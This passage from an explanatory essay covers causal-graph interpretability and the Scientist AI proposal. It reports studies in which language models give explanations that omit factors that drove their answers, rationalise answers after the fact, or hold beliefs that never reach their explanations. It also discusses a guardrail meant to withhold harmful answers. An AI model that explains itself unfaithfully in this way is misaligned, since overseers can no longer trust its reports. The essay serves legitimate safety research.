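When the graph is built into the model, nobody has to search for the variables. But the graph covers only the calculation from the concepts to the prediction, not how the encoder infers the concepts from the input. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a model that reads facial muscle movements from a photograph and then uses a graph to produce both an emotion and a written explanation. Training requires that switching off a relevant movement changes both, and that switching off an irrelevant one changes neither. The paper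 calls the explanation faithful by construction, but that guarantee covers only the steps after the encoder has assigned values to the muscle movements. If the encoder inferred a raised lip from the lighting, the explanation would still cite the lip and omit the lighting, just as the graph for the coloured digits omitted the green ink.

If a language model chose the variables and arrows, users also can't see why it chose them. A hospital that asks for the causes of breathlessness sees the variables the model listed, but not which ones it left out or why. The model can justify each arrow, but *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that hidden tendencies can shape both a decision and the explanation for it. The paper's test changes one thing in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions what was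 changed.

A builder could apply this to arrows by reversing the order of two variables in the question. If the arrow flips and the model still gives only medical reasons, its justification is incomplete. Asking the same question ten times and taking a vote, as De Felice's pipeline does, would not reveal the problem, because the same order influences all ten answers.

Such omissions occur in practice. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each fact in a medical question affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned that fact. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on GPT-4o's answer, but the model's explanations rarely mentioned it.

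### When the model writes its own graph

A language model can also write a graph for a particular case before answering, but the graph may be a rationalisation of an answer the model reached some other way. Ordinary written reasoning can have the same problem. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe could predict the final answer from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards a wrong answer made the model give that answer, and its reasoning then sometimes contained invented facts or a conclusion that did not follow.

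Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested causal graphs in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. Each problem lists which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim must be true. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes down the equivalence class as a graph before answering. This raised its F1 score from 77.5 to 86.5, whereas writing the analysis as prose lowered the score below that of answering directly, so the graph itself seems to contribute to the improvement.

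When the model's own graph was valid, its answer agreed with the graph 98.7% of the time, but this agreement alone does not show that the graph determined the answer. The researchers then replaced the graph with another valid one that implied the opposite answer. The model switched to the new answer in 90.1% of cases when the original problem was hidden, but in only 28.1% when it was visible. It is reasonable for the model to follow the problem over a graph that contradicts it, but this means that the graph is not a bottleneck when the model can also read the problem.

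Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a broader test with checklists and similar structures in place of causal graphs. They chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the answer, such as a grade that is the sum of checklist items. They then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. These are averages over 12 open-weight models:

| What the model writes first | Answer matches it before the edit | Answer matches both before and after |
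|---|---|---|
| Grading checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Answers to fact-checking questions | 70% | 46% |
| Query about a table | 29% | 22% |
| Steps of a computer program | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on program steps, falling from 74% to 16%, probably because it could compute the result from the program. In general, the models followed edits that introduced a mistake more readily than edits that corrected one, whereas a doctor fixing a checklist would need the opposite. Instructing a model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth did not reliably help. For Qwen-3 8B, the instruction raised the figure in the last column from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

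When the model only had to pass the structure to an ordinary program that computed the answer, the gap shrank to less than three points in most cases, so some of the original failures were mistakes in calculation. The program also removes the shortcut, since it receives only the structure. The Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, and all 12 models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may follow edits more reliably.

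### Separating a graph that drives the prediction from one that accompanies it

Readable structure is by itself weak evidence of how a model reached its prediction. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found almost no relation in Gemma-2-2B between the alignment scores of the concepts in the model's written reasoning and how much that reasoning affected its answer. The correlation was 0.04 on school science questions.

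*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) studies models that reason in hidden states instead of words. In one of these models, other researchers had found a pattern that resembled a step-by-step search through a network of links. The same pattern appeared in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it. Removing the hidden reasoning steps lowered the original model's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the task where the pattern appeared. On arithmetic, removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so how much a model depends on its hidden steps can vary by task.

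For the bronchitis graph, the following changes would give different results in the two cases:

| Change | Graph drives the prediction | Graph accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Set bronchitis to "absent" and leave the record alone | The chance of breathlessness falls to 10% | It stays about the same |
| Hide the record from the final step | The prediction stays the same | The prediction changes or gets worse |
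| Change the record but hold every concept value fixed | The prediction stays the same | The prediction can change |

Each test needs a control. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the order of the graph's entries without altering its content, and only 1% of the answers changed, so formatting does not explain the 90.1%. The size of a change also matters. If setting bronchitis to "absent" moves the prediction from 80% to 70%, the graph has some influence, but most of the prediction comes from elsewhere. A C²BM can respond strongly to a changed concept and still fail the last test in the table, because its weights depend on the record.

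A model could pass all three tests and still rationalise, choosing concept values to fit a prediction it has already made. It might predict "breathless" while reading the record, then enter "yes" for bronchitis to match, and the program would compute a high probability from the graph. A builder could make this harder by asking for the concept values before telling the model which outcome to predict. The builder could also push the model's activations towards the opposite answer, as in the work on post-hoc reasoning, and check whether its value for bronchitis changes when the record stays the same.

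## Graphs of natural-language statements in the Scientist AI proposal

Most of the systems described so far use a short list of concepts that stays fixed after training. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to remove that limit by letting any sentence that is either true or false serve as a variable. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the plan. The work now takes place at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025. Philanthropists gave it $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

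The safety argument rests mainly on training, which would reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens when people act on its answers. The named variables are a secondary safeguard that should let people see the reasons for an answer, and make a hidden goal easier to find if the system acquired one anyway.

### Readable theories and opaque answers

The 2025 design combines a world model with a neural network called the inference machine. The world model proposes theories, favouring those that are short and fit the data. Each theory is a fragment of a causal model, made up of a few statements about the world, their values, and arrows from direct causes to effects. The inference machine learns from examples that these theories generate and answers the user's questions.

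The theories alone aren't enough to answer most questions, because people rarely ask about an effect when they already know all its direct causes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rain and wet grass. Someone may know how often rain wets the grass, but to infer from wet grass whether it rained, they must also consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause. An exact calculation has to sum over all these possibilities, and realistic questions involve far too many, so the neural network learns to approximate the sum.

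This weakens the design as a bottleneck. The team expects that the quick answer, which is often the more precise one, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of flowing water but judges a splash by intuition. They propose letting users question any part of an explanation to get increasing detail.

### From sources to statements

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally define a statement-variable as a true-or-false variable named by a sentence that asserts something definite about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Yoshua uttered Hello!" also qualifies, but "Hello!" alone does not.

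The first stage, called contextualization, turns raw sources into statements that are safe to treat as true. It sorts them into two kinds. A factual observation records a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A communication act records only that someone said something, with the source and date. For an invented patient called Ana, the records might look like this:

| Source | Record | Kind |
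|---|---|---|
| A meter reading | "Ana's blood oxygen was 93% on 3 March 2026" | Factual observation |
| A doctor's note: "Ana has bronchitis" | "Dr Lee wrote on 3 March 2026 that Ana has bronchitis" | Communication act |
| A greeting: "Hello!" | "Ana said 'Hello!' on 3 March 2026" | Communication act |

Whether Ana really has bronchitis becomes a hidden variable whose probability the system has to estimate. If the internet filled with pages saying the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim. A system using these records would treat the extra pages mainly as evidence about the people who wrote them.

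The 2026 paper lists requirements for this sorting but does not give a finished algorithm. By default, the process classifies most sources as communication acts, which limits the damage from mistakes. But if it recorded Dr Lee's diagnosis as a measurement, the system would treat a possible error as an observed fact.

Nobody could draw the full causal graph, because the number of possible statements is unlimited. The formal paper therefore treats a causal model *W* as a computer program. Given any statement, the program returns the function that sets its value from its direct causes and some random noise. The system should not settle on one program. It should weigh all of them by Bayes' rule:

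P(*W* | data) ∝ P(*W*) × P(data | *W*)

The first factor on the right, the prior, could be larger for shorter programs. A causal claim can also be a statement, such as "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, so the system can assign a probability to an arrow in the graph as well as to a diagnosis.

### One query, worked through

Two components produce an answer in the 2026 design. The Predictor is a neural network that takes some context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Explainer is a trained model that proposes a few other statements relevant to the query and may join them in a chain or a graph. Only the Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed statements.

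Suppose the context is Ana's records and the query is "Ana will be breathless on 10 March 2026". The Predictor can answer immediately, and here it gives 0.65. The slower route goes as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a set of statements. Because Dr Lee's note contains a claim, the set has to include the claim itself, "Ana has bronchitis".
2. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement in the set.
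3. The Predictor estimates the probability of breathlessness for each combination of true and false statements.
4. The program weights these results by how likely each combination is, and adds them up.
5. It repeats the process with other sets and averages the answers.

Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of breathlessness at 0.8 if Ana has bronchitis and 0.1 if she does not. Two sets of statements might then give these results:

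| Proposed statements | Probabilities from the Predictor | Chance of breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana has bronchitis" | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.59 |
| "Dr Lee copied the diagnosis from last winter's notes" and "Ana has bronchitis" | Copied: 0.40. Bronchitis: 0.20 if copied, 0.80 if not, so 0.56 overall | 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.49 |

The average is 0.54. Twenty statements would have over a million combinations of truth values, so the real system would draw truth values at random from the Predictor's probabilities and average the results.

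A perfect Predictor would give the same answer by every route, because probabilities must satisfy

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ (over *z*) P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *z*, *x*)

where *x* is the context, *y* the query and *z* a combination of truth values for the proposed statements. The answers 0.65, 0.59 and 0.49 can't all be right. Averaging is useful only because the Predictor is imperfect, and its benefit depends on the Predictor judging the smaller questions better than the original one. Training would also penalise such disagreements.

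### How far the statements act as a bottleneck

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the strongest claim about this design in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. They write that predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", namely a causal model with variables named in natural language, which is a stricter requirement than the one in the formal paper.

The Predictor may answer directly, without using any proposed statements, as with the 0.65 in the example. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for direct and averaged answers. A user who wants an explanation would need to know which kind the system gave.

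The averaged answer isn't a strict bottleneck either, because the context *x* appears in every term of the formula. In a strict bottleneck, equal concept values must produce equal predictions. If another patient, Ben, has the same note as Ana but lower blood oxygen, the Predictor might give him the same 0.70 chance of bronchitis but raise the chance of breathlessness with bronchitis from 0.80 to 0.95. His predicted chance of breathlessness would then be 0.70, compared with 0.59 for Ana. The explanation would list the same sentence with the same probability for both patients and would not mention oxygen.

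The arrows may not represent causes. The formal definition lets the Explainer supply a graph that sets the order for multiplying probabilities, and any order gives a valid calculation. In the second set above, the program first estimates how likely it is that Dr Lee copied the diagnosis, then how likely bronchitis is in each case. A diagram of this calculation would have an arrow from copying to bronchitis, although copying a note does not make anyone ill. In reality, bronchitis and copying are both possible causes of the note. Fornasiere and colleagues want the statements to form causal hypotheses, but a reader would need to know whether a graph shows causes or only the order of calculation.

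Still, the averaged answer has an advantage over a language model's free-form explanation, which may be a rationalisation. The averaged answer is calculated from the probabilities of the statements. If the chance of breathlessness were 0.65 both with and without bronchitis, anyone who saw both figures would notice that the statement about bronchitis had no effect on the answer.

The open vocabulary also makes auditing harder. An auditor can inspect a small fixed graph once, before anyone uses the model. But the Explainer can choose new statements for every query, so an auditor could only check a sample of them.

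### Whether the sentences keep their meaning

The network could give "Ana has bronchitis" a private meaning, such as "Ana has bronchitis or owns an inhaler". Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage this through what they call semantic anchoring. The same statement has to help explain doctors' notes, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many authors and periods. A private meaning needs extra description and fits some of these worse than the ordinary meaning, which explains them all together.

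Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this pressure could be. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, and the private meaning takes 30 more bits to describe than the ordinary one. Suppose also that the ordinary meaning gives each of 100 related records a probability of 0.9, while the private one gives each 0.8. The private meaning then loses another 100 × log₂(0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 17 bits. The total of 47 bits means odds of about 140 trillion to one against the private meaning.

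The argument is much weaker against a private meaning that fits the records well. Suppose "Ana has bronchitis" came to mean "a doctor would say that Ana has bronchitis". If the evidence is doctors' notes, this meaning might fit better than the true one, because it also accounts for mistakes that doctors share. If it gave each of 100 notes a probability of 0.95 and the true meaning gave each 0.85, it would gain 16 bits over the true meaning.

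A good model of the clinic needs one variable for the disease and another for the doctors' opinion. Compression explains why the model would contain both, but it doesn't obviously settle which of them the sentence names. The best evidence for the intended meaning comes from factual observations such as test results, which use the factual form directly and follow the disease even when doctors are wrong. The team hopes that the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X" will carry over to subjects with few measurements, because language builds new sentences out of familiar parts. They also say the system should be uncertain or decline to answer where anchoring is weak. To do this, it would have to recognise weak anchoring, which is difficult if the private meaning fits nearly all the data.

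Bengio and colleagues present all this as an assumption and want developers to test it in any real implementation. They suggest paraphrase, translation and minimal-pair tests like those for small bottlenecks, as well as checks on contradictions and entailments. For example, the probabilities of "Ana has bronchitis" and "Ana does not have bronchitis" should add to 1, and "Ana has chronic bronchitis" should never be more probable than "Ana has bronchitis".

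A sentence about doctors' opinions could pass most of these tests. The suggested comparison between two forms of a claim, "Ana has bronchitis" and "Dr Lee wrote that Ana has bronchitis", would be more revealing, but it could expose the problem only in cases where the testers know the doctor was wrong.

### Whether readable theories can predict as well as opaque networks

Bengio and colleagues claim in their 2025 paper that the approach can be much more interpretable than a single large network while predicting as well or better. An open vocabulary addresses one cause of lost accuracy in small bottlenecks. For example, if "smoker" alone predicts breathlessness poorly, the Explainer can add a statement about bronchitis.

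The proposal's main argument is that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules. If a system could learn the "rules" of medicine from a moderate amount of data, it could likewise generate as many practice cases as computing power allowed, including rare and dangerous ones. Its proponents also expect theories made of many small mechanisms to hold up better in new conditions.

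The comparison with Go leaves out the hardest step, learning the rules, because the rules of Go were known in advance. The team acknowledges that methods of this type have generally done less well when the system had to learn the rules, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tried the algorithms they favour at the scale of frontier AI. They think better methods for approximate inference could change this.

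A good theory may also be hard to find. The Scientist AI proposal compares the search to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, which shows only the height of the climber's current location. The system could miss the best explanation and have no sign that it exists. Giving it every theory published by human scientists would help, but would not supply the theories that nobody has thought of. Small bottlenecks have the same problem when nobody lists a relevant variable.

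The 2026 paper also argues that the new format loses nothing an ordinary language model could learn. For the unfinished sentence "The patient has", one can construct a statement for each possible next word that is true if the text continues with that word. A language model computes exactly these statements' probabilities when it predicts the next word. This shows that the format can express such predictions, but not that training would reach the same accuracy with the same resources, which Bengio and colleagues say they have not verified with current methods.

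Even if the claim about accuracy is right, it applies to the whole system. The theories would be readable, but much of the predictive power would come from the network that draws conclusions from them. The 2025 paper states that this inference machinery does not need to be as interpretable as the theories. It also allows a theory to include a specialised machine-learning predictor for one variable as a last resort. A preference for short theories should keep this rare, but in those cases an arrow in the graph would represent an opaque model.

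### Causes that the records cannot settle

A system that only reads existing data may be unable to tell which causal graph is correct. In the example at the start, three graphs of smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness fitted the same observations.

The formal paper handles this partly by assuming that at least one candidate causal model is correct, and that the growing dataset eventually reveals everything about the correct model that observable facts could reveal. The second assumption doesn't help distinguish between models that agree on every observable fact. Bengio and colleagues point out that some causal models in their framework can't be told apart. For example, no data could show whether a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds or the reverse.

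The data would include published experiments, which would help because other people have already made the interventions. Dates would help too, because the framework excludes causes that come after their effects. If records showed that people started smoking before they developed bronchitis, only the correct chain of the three graphs would remain. Background knowledge from text could settle other arrows, although language models often propose wrong ones.

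Where none of this is enough, the system should stay uncertain. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system would average over both and would not seek an experiment to decide between them. Suppose it gave each of the three graphs a probability of one third. The graphs predict that after a perfect cure for bronchitis, 10%, 42% and 10% of people will be breathless, so the averaged answer is 21%. This reasonably summarizes what the system can infer, but none of the graphs predicts it. The separate predictions and the reason they differ would be more useful to a health service planning for the cure.

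### Sentences without a clear truth value

The framework assumes that each statement is either true or false, but many useful sentences are less precise. Suppose Ana has a chest infection that will clear up in two weeks. "Ana has bronchitis" might have a probability of 0.9 if "bronchitis" includes short infections and 0.2 if it covers only the long-term disease.

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat ambiguity as uncertainty rather than confidently pick one reading. If both readings were equally likely, it would answer 0.55. This avoids a confident mistake, but the user couldn't tell from the number whether the uncertainty was medical or came from the wording. Further tests on Ana wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, so the user would have to ask a more precise question.

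The problem is harder for interventions. In the cholesterol example, the effect of setting the total to "medium" depended on how someone did it. With an open vocabulary instead of a fixed list, the Explainer could address this by proposing separate statements about LDL and HDL. It would still have to recognise that the broader term covers interventions with different effects. The team expects to need a mathematical framework that handles such constraints and different levels of description better, and leaves this to later work.

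The system can always record moral and other contested claims as statements about who said what. "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. This lets the system learn from such texts, but the claims about accuracy cover only statements with a definite truth value, and the team does not guarantee that the system would reach the moral truth.

### Beliefs that never become sentences

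Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. A capable model may contain information that is missing from its answers, and its developers need a way to get the model to report it. In Ana's case, the Predictor's network might detect an early sign of heart failure from a pattern in her notes that has no name. Its estimate of breathlessness would then rise, but the explanation would mention only bronchitis.

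The formal paper offers two main replies. The first is that the Explainer has to state which hidden variables it relies on, and the Predictor checks each one. The second is that the resulting probabilities feed into the answer and into training, so an explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistencies that training penalises.

These replies work best for knowledge that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved the problem, because the system's internal representations could contain beliefs that the Explainer never states. Training the direct and averaged answers to agree may not solve it either. The Predictor still has Ana's notes when it estimates the chance of breathlessness with and without bronchitis, so it can use the unnamed sign in both estimates. The direct and averaged answers would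 then agree perfectly, but the explanation would still leave out the heart.

The team argues that the system can be safe even so. Before it releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether doing so would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would still raise that risk too much with the guardrail in place. The paper proves that

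P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof assumes that *C* is finite. The bound is reassuring only if the product of *R* and *C* is small, and the paper gives informal arguments that it is.

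The proposal's safety argument relies mainly on the claim that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. The team stresses that this number is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

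The independence of errors matters a great deal because one misunderstood word could cause thousands of them at once. If the Predictor had a 1% chance of learning a meaning of "harm" that left out slow psychological damage, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring together could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic error in meaning would be dangerous if it favoured a harmful outcome. They expect such errors to be rare because they would have to stay consistent across paraphrases and related statements, and nothing in training would reward them. The safety argument therefore depends on a few important words keeping their meaning, though it doesn't require every belief to appear in the graph.

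### Experiments up to December 2026

As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page reported no results from a Scientist AI prototype, though unpublished results may exist. The one experiment on the page tests whether ordinary language models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activations. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, says the paper's case rests on assumptions and that the team proposes experiments to test them. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales.

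An outside study, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), gives some indirect evidence about the averaging step. It tested whether seven ordinary language models give the same answer directly and by way of a hidden variable. In one type of problem, a model read reports about a claim and had to judge from a source's track record whether the source was careful or careless. Potash asked in separate conversations for the probability of the claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. Every problem had an exact correct answer.

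The best models were nearly consistent, with the two routes differing on average by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly consistent on the simpler invented problems that stated every number, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was inconsistent on some harder problems that also stated every number. The gaps were largest for claims that had several linked parts and described the reliability of sources only in words.

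For the Scientist AI, it matters more which route was closer to the truth when the two disagreed. The table covers problems with a large disagreement and leaves out the two most consistent models, which had very few. Errors are in log-odds, where an error of 1 turns a true 50% into 73% or 27%:

| Model | Problems | Error, direct answer | Error, by way of the hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
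| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Going through the hidden variable made Gemini more accurate but DeepSeek and Haiku less accurate, so splitting a question into named parts does not reliably improve the answer. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from estimating the hidden variable itself. Disagreement between the direct answer and the one reached through the hidden variable was still a useful warning of error. For every model, the direct answer was on average at least twice as far from the truth when the two disagreed strongly as when they nearly matched. This is partly automatic, since at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

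These models were not trained in the way LawZero proposes, and they could reason at length before giving a "direct" answer. Potash also chose the hidden variables, so the study does not test whether an Explainer would find good ones.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a closer test: further training an existing language model on contextualized records with the Scientist AI's objective, then checking whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. The real Predictor would start from a random network, so this test would not show whether training from scratch can produce a capable Predictor.
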